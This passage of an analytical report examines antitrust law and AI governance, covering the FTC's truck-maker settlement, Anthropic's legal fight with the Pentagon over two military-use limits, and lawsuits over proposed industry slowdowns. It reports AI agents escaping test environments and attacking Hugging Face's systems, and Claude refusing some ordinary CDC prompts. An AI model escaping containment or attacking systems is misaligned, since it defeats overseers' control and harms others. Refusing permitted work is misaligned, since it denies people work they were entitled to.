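The officials argue that if all the main manufacturers agree to sell fewer diesel trucks, buyers have to pay more for them or switch to something else. Ferguson, Holyoak and Meador (2025), in *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson*, cite an industry estimate that a heavy battery-electric truck costs about $400,000 and a diesel one about $180,000. The FTC also quotes California's staff, who acknowledged that the rules had led to "significantly fewer legacy engines being available". Customers and hauliers who never agreed to the deal would bear much of this cost.

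Defenders of such agreements can reply that prices leave out the harm that exhaust and carbon emissions do to other people, such as someone with asthma who lives beside a motorway. This is a good argument for an emissions rule, but American antitrust law does not let competitors agree to trade higher prices for lower emissions on the public's behalf. Ferguson and colleagues have strong legal support for insisting that environmental goals do not excuse collusion. Their suggestion that most such efforts are a cover for higher profits is weaker, since the truck makers were trying to get out of their agreement.

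The democratic objection resembles the Bangladeshi case against the Accord. The FTC argues that legislators and regulators answer to voters while companies do not, so a contract that keeps a rule in effect after it has lost its legal basis lets officials and companies escape voters' control. But E&E News' *Truck-makers vow to shun California emission deals after FTC probe* reports that the FTC's settlement undercuts California's authority to regulate. Californians had elected the government that made the deal, and their regulators had negotiated it openly. The FTC concedes that California could in theory have changed the arrangement.

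The objection is stronger against the financial alliances, because no legislature had adopted their targets. But the alliances were also less powerful than a cartel of producers. A coal company that lost one insurer could look for another outside the alliance, so officials would have to show that enough insurers had acted together to make finding one difficult.

Officials have also given reason to doubt that competition is their only concern. Ferguson and colleagues write that the truck makers' commitments advance President Trump's mission to "unleash American energy dominance", and that fossil fuels are key to prosperity and national security. In 2020 John Elias, an official in the Justice Department's antitrust division, testified that its leaders had ordered the inquiry into the carmakers the day after Trump attacked their deal on Twitter. The head of the division defended the inquiry.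 A political motive would give companies reason to expect officials to take a different position after the next election, though it would not make the legal argument wrong.

The truck makers' promises to the FTC have no expiry date. The companies agreed never again to sign an agreement with an American state that fixes output or emissions levels and lets competitors enforce it against one another, or one that contains a Dead Hand Provision. The FTC had complained that California's deal constrained future voters, but its own settlement limits the agreements that future state governments can make with the same companies, unless a later commission releases them.

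## Anthropic and the Pentagon: a company's limits on military use of its AI

Antitrust law threatened the climate alliances because they were agreements among competitors. Anthropic, the American developer of the AI model Claude, acted alone in February 2026 when it refused to let the US military use Claude for every lawful purpose. It therefore had no agreement that could be challenged under antitrust law. But the government was also its customer and could punish it through procurement. In late November Anthropic still had its limits on military use, and the Pentagon said it no longer used Claude for war.

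### Two limits in a contract

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The fullest public account of the terms is in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in which Judge Rita Lin decided one of the two cases that followed. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200m. Anthropic also held a Top Secret facility clearance, obtained after 18 months of vetting.

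Anthropic restricts the commercial Claude by training the model to behave as intended, running software that can detect and sometimes stop harmful use, and making customers accept a usage policy. Claude Gov's monitoring software was much weaker. It gave each prompt a risk score but could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the scores. The usage policy was also looser. The Pentagon could use the model to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but the policy always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", which broadly means letting the AI select and attack targets without a human decision.

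These two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not read the Pentagon's prompts, and after delivery it could not alter a model or switch it off. The chance that someone would find a breach (p in the earlier compliance condition) was therefore close to zero unless an official or contractor spoke up. The clauses could still influence officials who prefer not to break a contract, and the Pentagon evidently cared enough to fight over them.

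Training can make a model refuse requests that no contract prohibits. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the agency suspected malice. The judges in Washington later gave the incident more weight than Lin did.

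### What the Pentagon wanted instead

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war (the Trump administration's name for the secretary of defence), ordered officials to put similar wording into every contract for AI services. Under such a clause the law still limits what the military may do, but the supplier cannot add limits of its own.

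Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where mistakes could have grave consequences. He also argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

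The argument for the weapons limit is about what the product can safely do, much like an aircraft manufacturer's stated maximum load. The argument for the surveillance limit is partly about that too, but it also implies that the law allows too much, which is a political judgement. The complaint that Anthropic was making policy is therefore stronger against the surveillance limit, even though that limit has less to do with fighting wars.

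Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and other agencies. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits, much as South Africa had ordered Standard Oil of California to sell to its army in 1983. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is too dangerous for the government to use and the second that the government needs it. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February.

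### The measures of 27 February

At 3:47 p.m. the next day, President Trump used a Truth Social post to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. He gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic was unhelpful in the meantime.

A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced two more measures on X. He directed his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and he declared that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, the second measure barred even a company that sold boots to the army from using Claude in its payroll office.

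Agencies began to obey the same day. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, suspended Claude on its AI platform, and the federal personnel office blocked access. On 28 February, the nuclear regulator turned down a request to authorise Claude. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the measures. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competitor's model for its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which has no role in warfare.

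On 2 March Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief and lead negotiator with Anthropic, wrote the memo that justified the designation, in which he called the company an unacceptable national security threat. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on the 4th. That morning Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and to extend the ban to contractors' work for the department.

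### What a supply-chain designation does

The designation lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from certain contracts without the hearings that normally precede a ban. One version, Section 3252 of the law governing the armed forces, was created by Congress in 2010 because it feared that suppliers might plant malicious code or counterfeit parts in military systems. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) describes the designation as normally reserved for companies tied to foreign adversaries.

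The exclusion covers subcontractors as well as direct suppliers, so it affects companies that have no dispute with the Pentagon. A software contractor may have to find and replace every use of Claude in what it sells to the military. Trade associations told Lin that their members had terminated contracts and frozen partnerships, and had no clear guidance about products that already contained work done with Claude.

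A Section 3252 designation, however, applies only to national security systems. It does not authorise the Pentagon to expel a company from other agencies or to control contractors' private business. The government eventually conceded that Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity had no basis in the statute. The ban could still frighten companies. Several law firms had suggested that their clients reconsider doing business with Anthropic, and Lin pointed out that the Pentagon could quietly enforce the ban by denying the next contract to a contractor that ignored it.

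The $200m agreement, worth at most $100m a year over two years, was a small part of what Anthropic could lose. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would take away 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and several billion dollars of its total revenue in 2026. The company prepared these figures for a lawsuit, so they may be too high. But even if the losses were much smaller, the government could do more damage through Anthropic's other customers than by cancelling its own agreement.

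### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had based the designation on both Section 3252 and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). Anthropic challenged both grounds on 9 March, but had to do so in separate courts. A company excluded under FASCSA has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic challenged the Section 3252 designation, Trump's order and the contractor ban in Lin's court in San Francisco.

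| | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal trial court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Early ruling | Blocked, 26 March | Left in force, 8 April |
| Main ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Upheld 2–1, 25 September |

Lin's injunction of 26 March temporarily blocked Trump's order and Hegseth's measures under Section 3252, but did not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude. The government appealed on 2 April, but both sides then asked the appeals court for the western states to wait for the D.C. Circuit.

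The D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the FASCSA designation while it considered the case. According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with the military's supply of AI during a war. The United States was then fighting Iran, and Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reports that the Pentagon used Claude to support its operations there even after the talks collapsed. At the hearing on 19 May, two of the three judges, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, questioned whether they could second-guess Hegseth at all. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Rao as calling the model "a fundamental black box". The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, sharply criticized Hegseth's decision.

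On 27 August Lin gave final judgment for Anthropic on most of its claims. A week later Michael announced that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" for the department and the defence industry, as Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026) reports. The FASCSA designation was outside Lin's case, so the announcement was largely correct, even though it sounded like defiance of the court. It would have been wrong only if Michael meant that contractors had to avoid Anthropic in their private business, since Lin had struck down that ban.

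### The finding of retaliation

Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, which the First Amendment forbids. Part of her evidence was that Trump and Hegseth acted the day after Amodei's public refusal. In his post, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and in his memo, Michael gave the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown. The two limits, by contrast, had been in the Pentagon's terms all along, and nobody there had called them a security risk.

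The technical reasons also failed. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. After Anthropic produced evidence that it could not do this, the government dropped the claim and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future version. But the Pentagon tests each version before using it, and the government accepted that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

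Lin's order also lists procedural failures. The Pentagon's rules required a risk assessment from its under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, wrote it instead. Hegseth's letters to Congress should have explained why milder measures would not work, but they did not. Anthropic had no chance to respond before the government imposed the ban.

The government mainly replied that the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly. That plausibly explains why the Pentagon dropped Anthropic as a supplier, because Hegseth wanted the new clause in every AI contract, but it doesn't explain why contractors were banned from unrelated dealings with Anthropic. The government also weakened its argument by claiming that Anthropic could have corrupted the model whatever terms it accepted, which would have made the refusal irrelevant. Still, Lin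 left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier lawfully, and she rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump's order violated the separation of powers.

### Why the D.C. Circuit ruled the other way

Katsas and Rao upheld the FASCSA designation on 25 September. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that they relied on the words "any person", which they read as covering a supplier with no hostile intent. They accepted that Anthropic's training of Claude could restrict military operations even if the company had no access to the model after delivery. They also held that the Pentagon's failure to give Anthropic the advance procedure FASCSA requires was harmless error.

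The difference in wording explains how one designation could survive after Lin struck down the other. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) notes that the majority did not dispute Lin's view that Section 3252 requires a bad motive, or that Anthropic had none. Henderson dissented because she thought FASCSA also required malicious intent.

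The two courts disagreed about whether the designation was retaliation. Katsas and Rao concluded that Anthropic's refusal of a contract term had prompted it and that the company's public advocacy had played no part. Lin had reached the opposite conclusion from the same events. The courts also interpreted one incident differently. According to Steptoe, the majority relied on evidence that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms. Lin found only that an unnamed executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation, and that Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object.

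The majority's concern about reliability is reasonable, because a model that refuses an instruction in the middle of a battle can get people killed, even if the supplier meant well. But the CDC's problem arose with the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic helped solve it. An open ban on two uses is also easier to plan around than hidden code, because the buyer can read the contract and use something else for those tasks.

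National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the decision may let officials use FASCSA against any domestic supplier whose restrictions conflict with the government's plans. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that contractors using Anthropic's models face legal risk and disruption after this ruling, despite the company's victory in California. According to Mondaq, a contractor still has no duty to remove Claude until a contracting officer tells it to in writing.

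On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

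### The case against a supplier's veto

The government's argument about who should control the military is better than its argument about sabotage. The America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. Joel Thayer, a senior fellow there, accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business. He objects to a company becoming embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Voters can remove a president who misuses the army but have no say over Anthropic's management.

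As an example of how such a veto might work, Michael told the court that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. His account comes from one side of a lawsuit, but if it is accurate, a commander under fire might have to wait for an executive to answer the phone, and few governments would accept that. Amodei said publicly that the Pentagon makes military decisions and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

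Government lawyers also argued in July that a model is too "staggeringly enormous and opaque" to check like hardware, according to *Judge* (Huamani, 2026). This difficulty is real but applies equally to the models the Pentagon would buy instead. A better reason for a formal exclusion is that cancelling Anthropic's contract would leave Claude inside other contractors' products. Lin replied that Michael had not given this reason in his memo and that ordinary procurement rules appeared to deal with risky subcontractors.

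The argument from democratic control justifies the government in refusing Anthropic's terms and buying elsewhere, a right Anthropic never disputed, but not in telling a boot manufacturer which payroll software to use. Courts and laws passed by Congress are also part of democratic control, and the government admitted that no statute authorised this order.

### What rivals agreed to, and what Anthropic lost

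OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the measures of 27 February. Hegseth's January instruction required "any lawful use" wording in such contracts. OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly also agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked message to his staff, though he was not a neutral judge of a competitor's contract. It is unclear from the public court record whether the safety layer prevents anything the law allows, so one cannot conclude that OpenAI gave up every limit or that it won the ones Anthropic was refused. Some employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity.

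Anthropic has shown no sign of abandoning its two limits. On 20 November Michael told CNBC that the company was "definitely" a supply-chain risk because its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Those restrictions are much broader than the two limits in the court record, so Michael may have been speaking loosely or about different terms. When asked whether the Pentagon still used Claude, he said it did not for "war activities" or for the things Anthropic refuses to do, but he did not rule out other uses.

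The effect on Anthropic's federal business is less clear. According to the Clearinghouse's summary, the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with the company after the designation. But in the California case the government argued that Anthropic had not yet lost its federal contracts. Lin attributed that to her injunction. The two statements may refer to different contracts or dates. Other parts of the government wanted more from Anthropic. In April the White House discussed working with the company on Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity skills, and Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy the model.

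The government also pointed to reports from April and June that Anthropic's revenue was growing. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction had blocked the widest measures since March. Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of almost $2 trillion, according to Freedom Bunker, so investors evidently did not expect the dispute to ruin it. The valuation doesn't show how much Anthropic would have earned without the dispute, or what would have happened if Hegseth's contractor ban had stayed in force. A smaller company that sold mainly to the military would have found it much harder to refuse.

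### One supplier's leverage

Anthropic's leverage came from the Pentagon's need for Claude, which depended on how good the alternatives were and how quickly they could replace it. Suppose, with invented figures, that Claude is worth $400m a year to the Pentagon and a rival's model $360m. If the rival is already installed, losing Claude for two years costs the Pentagon $80m. If installing the rival takes six months, and the Pentagon has neither model in the meantime, the loss over the same two years is $260m.

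The six-month phase-out was designed to avoid that gap by requiring Anthropic to keep supplying Claude while the Pentagon prepared to replace it. Trump's threat of criminal consequences made it risky for Anthropic to stop earlier, although Amodei had already offered to help with a transition. The Pentagon has since tried to prevent any supplier from having this leverage again. In May, Michael said that the Pentagon had been "single-threaded" on one AI vendor and never would be again, according to Washington Technology's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. This policy is sensible for any buyer, but it also makes the next developer that insists on a limit easier to replace.

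Anthropic's refusal could keep Claude out of uses the company considered unsafe or wrong, provided that the Pentagon respected the contract or stopped using the model. But the Pentagon could still do the same things with another model. If OpenAI's model is less reliable at choosing targets, Anthropic's refusal might make autonomous weapons more dangerous. If the models are equally unreliable, the refusal makes no difference to the people targeted unless it leads someone else to refuse too.

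The dispute could persuade others because it brought the two uses to public attention and forced the government to defend its conduct in court. But the punishment gave other suppliers a reason to keep quiet. In April a source in the contracting industry told Nextgov/FCW that companies feared losing work over past decisions or public positions, even when they had done the job well. Lin's ruling reduced that fear, but the D.C. Circuit's ruling probably revived it.

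The Pentagon would have no one to switch to if every capable developer refused the same two uses. A law could impose those limits on all of them, and Anthropic has supported AI regulation. Without such a law, each developer would have to either refuse independently and risk losing the contract to a competitor, or agree with its competitors in advance and risk an antitrust case.

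## AI developers' plans to slow down together: the question of legal cover

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that competing developers coordinate on how fast they improve their models, a much broader matter than military use. The leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind expressed support the same day, and within a week four of the companies' customers had sued. In mid-November lawyers were still debating whether such cooperation needs an exemption from antitrust law. Meanwhile, OpenAI and Anthropic independently paused or delayed some of their work.

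### The September essay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and he thought progress could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. The second was an attack in July on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes how about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face's systems. The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

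Amodei proposed three steps. First, each developer would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic promised to do this whether or not its rivals did. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei did not ask anyone to halt training, and he acknowledged that some of the coordination between companies would be "legally challenging" without government support.

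Two of his rivals expressed support, but neither had endorsed the whole plan, as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and promised evaluators the same access, in a post that *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reproduces. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI wrote "Dario is right".

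Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That would be much weaker than Amodei's proposal. About 95% of the agents that escaped in July ran a model that OpenAI used only internally, so withholding it from the public would not have prevented the attack.

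### The subscribers' lawsuit

Customers filed *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* in a federal court in northern California on 18 September. They accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to improve their competing products more slowly, in breach of the Sherman Act. They are suing on behalf of everyone in the United States who pays for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, and want triple damages and a court order against the alleged agreement.

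*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance, which would mean the companies made their agreement "in public". They cite no internal documents or confidential witnesses. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), they point to a July statement in which senior employees of several developers acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. They also cite OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, who confirmed on 15 September that his company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

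Amodei had written that the companies would need a government waiver for some of their conversations. The plaintiffs cite this as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and OpenAI's decision not to wait for a waiver as proof of intent. The first argument is troubling because it would make it risky to ask for permission. A company can seek legal advice about a conversation without having agreed to anything.

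The plaintiffs' main difficulty will be proving an agreement. Altman agreed with Amodei's opinion and made a promise about evaluators, but he named no speed limit or release date. The private talks also appear to have been about safety cooperation rather than a slowdown, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, which summarises a Bloomberg report.

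The plaintiffs must also show that subscribers received worse products than they would have without the alleged agreement. In November a Berkeley non-profit, Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Progress might have been faster still without the agreement, but that would be hard to prove.

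The companies can't dismiss the risk, though, because public climate commitments counted against BlackRock in the Texas case. If the judge in California takes a similar view of the AI companies' statements, the plaintiffs could obtain internal messages about the private talks, and those messages may matter more than anything in Amodei's essay.

The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down by itself, and they do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that they also do not object to companies asking the government for regulation. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, Google face federal antitrust lawsuit*, one plaintiff, the lawyer Cheyenne Hunt, complained that the companies had written a deal they could change whenever it suited them. She also claimed that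 the deal gave the Speaker of the House an excuse to adjourn before passing a binding law, but she offered little evidence beyond the timing.

Hunt's criticism addresses a weakness of voluntary regimes, but it is harder to reconcile with the damages claim. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer has warned that AI "could kill us all" if companies control safety through private agreements, while his clients seek compensation as customers because their chatbots may improve too slowly.

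*Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) reports that the court had not certified a class by 3 October, so the four plaintiffs did not yet represent other subscribers.

### The request for a waiver

Amodei wrote that the government would not have to join the companies' talks but would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Anthropic had already asked for guidance on how competitors could cooperate on safety under existing antitrust law, in a request quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025).

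Altman disagreed, replying that OpenAI did not have to wait for an exemption or legislation to start the work, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). That position is defensible for talks about testing methods, but it would be much riskier for a joint limit on the speed of development, which Altman had not publicly accepted.

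It is also unclear how much legal protection the companies want. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. A waiver that covered only conversations between the companies would not protect a slowdown they agreed on.

The Trump administration's "moat-digging" charge is that large developers want to keep competitors out. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman who obtained the truck makers' promises, had made a similar argument on 15 September, speaking for himself. *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, a Reuters report in the Indian Express, quotes him as saying that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption. He thought the combination would protect established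 companies from new ones.

Ferguson had another reason to object, because a coordinated slowdown would reduce competition that he had praised. In August he described competition between developers as "pretty ferocious" and cited their almost weekly releases as evidence that the market was healthy, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026).

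President Trump opposed the slowdown itself. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* reports that he called the safety concerns a "hoax", and that Altman reportedly told employees the companies would have to create an industry standards body without relying on the government to lead. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes Trump's reason as "whoever wins AI wins". The fear of falling behind China is not foolish, and Amodei shares it, which is partly why he rejects a complete pause.

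Opposition also came from outside the administration. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes doubts in Congress and among smaller technology companies. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to a small group of companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". Cohere competes with those companies, but its complaint is reasonable, since a group of leading developers could choose limits that suit their own products. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for a waiver a ruse.

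Many antitrust specialists think real safety work needs no exemption. Several told Reuters that existing legal doctrines allow companies to cooperate to prevent a catastrophe. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also argues that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. But the case against needing an exemption is weakest for a joint slowdown. For *AI & Antitrust* (17 November 2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors whether coordinating the release of new capabilities should count as ordinary safety cooperation or needs special protection.

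### Threat data and release dates

Companies can describe a plan to the Justice Department in writing before they carry it out, and the department replies with a business review letter stating whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. A favourable letter gives some comfort, but it covers only the plan described, and the department may change its mind. The letter also does not bind the FTC, state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, so it would not have prevented the subscribers from suing.

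The department used such a letter in 2000 to approve an electricity research institute's plan for sharing information about cyber threats. In 2014 the department and the FTC said in a joint statement that properly designed sharing of this kind was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They reasoned that threat data is usually technical. If one bank tells another which internet address an attack came from, the second bank can block that address without learning anything about the first bank's prices or plans.

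Much information about AI safety is similar to the information the 2014 statement covers. A developer could warn others about a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards, or about the flaw that let an agent escape from a test environment. A release date is different because competitors can learn from it how long they can delay their own products without losing customers. If they all know that nobody will start training a new model before March, they can slow down without making an explicit promise. The 2014 statement therefore gives little support to companies that exchange their schedules.

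Some safety reports contain competitively sensitive information. A warning that an unreleased model can break into banks may help others prepare, but it also reveals how capable the model is and perhaps how close it is to release. Developers could reduce this problem by leaving out the model's name and release schedule, or by sending the report through an intermediary that removes them.

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed an exemption that follows the threat-data model. Asianet Newsable reports that it would let developers share information about cyber and biological threats, loss of control over AI, and Chinese companies' attempts to extract data. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg in September that the proposal had become part of the annual defence bill. As reported, the exemption would not let developers agree on how fast to train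 models.

Holland & Knight point to an older law, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, but find it gives only partial protection. Under the act, courts must judge qualifying joint research by its effects, and damages are limited to the actual loss if the companies notify the government. Developers could use it for a joint laboratory that studies why agents escape. But the act generally excludes agreements that restrict the members' other research, so it offers little to companies that want to limit one another's training.

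The agencies could also publish new guidance. An article in Lawfare, an online publication about law and national security, proposes that they promise to judge good-faith safety research by its effects instead of condemning it outright. This would make research partnerships less risky, but private plaintiffs could still sue, and a court could disagree with the agencies.

### Forms of cooperation graded by legal risk

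The grades below are rough judgements that apply American antitrust law to six possible arrangements.

| Arrangement | Possible antitrust objection | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| One company pauses alone | None, if it has no understanding with a rival | Very low |
| Companies share incident data | The data may reveal release plans | Low |
| Companies adopt common tests | The tests may exclude smaller rivals | Low to moderate |
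| An independent auditor's findings trigger pauses | Rivals may be coordinating through the auditor | Moderate to high |
| Companies agree to slow down | They are restricting output or innovation | High |
| A law requires a pause | None, if companies only do what the law requires | Very low |

Even a company that pauses alone must be careful how it announces the decision. In 2006 the FTC settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of coupon inserts, which had used a call with investors to signal to its main rival how they could end a price war. A chief executive who says "we will stop training if our competitors do" may be making a similar invitation, and would be much safer saying only that his company will stop for six weeks.

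Developers can use common tests with fairly little legal risk if each decides for itself what to do with the results. The risk grows if companies use the tests to cut off a competitor. In 1961 the Supreme Court let a burner manufacturer sue a gas industry association that had refused to approve its product, because the association's members would not supply gas for unapproved burners. Cloud companies that jointly refused computing power to any developer that failed a private test might face the same claim.

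The arrangement with an auditor is harder to judge. Suppose three developers each sign a contract with the same auditor and promise to stop training a model if the auditor finds it can escape human control. Even if none of them has signed anything with a competitor, a court could infer an agreement between them if each signed only because it knew the others would. The developers would reduce this risk by letting the auditor set the standard and keep each developer's plans confidential. It would also help if a bad result stopped only the developer whose model had failed, because stopping all three would make the arrangement look much more like an agreed slowdown.

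An agreed slowdown is legally risky because the details that make it effective also make it look like a cartel. A Lawfare article quotes Anthropic's view that a credible pause needs rules about what starts it, what ends it and who decides. Without these rules, a developer could claim to have paused but keep training. But the rules would also be a detailed agreement among competitors about when they may bring products to market, and a court might condemn it without considering their reasons.

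The developers could argue that a slowdown improves their products by making them safer, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in the engineers' case. In their complaint, quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, the subscribers argue, as the Court did, that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous".

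### What companies did alone

OpenAI stopped work several times in 2026, usually after something had gone wrong. After the attack on Hugging Face, it paused work on its next model, Astra, and paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, according to Holland & Knight. In late September, Fortune reported that the company was pausing training for a second time because its agents had again escaped from a secure environment. On 28 September, it halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

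Anthropic had weakened its own commitment in February, when it dropped a pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. That change is consistent with the September essay, since both rest on the assumption that a company that stops alone may only give up its position to a less careful one.

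On 30 November, however, Anthropic announced a delay that did not depend on its rivals. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, explains that the company put off the first main stage of training for its next model from November to January. The delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if Amodei is not satisfied with progress on safety. He said no particular incident prompted it.

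Amodei called the delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would lose half of it by waiting six weeks while its competitors kept working. If they all waited, the lead would stay the same, so an agreement appeals to the companies and makes antitrust officials suspicious.

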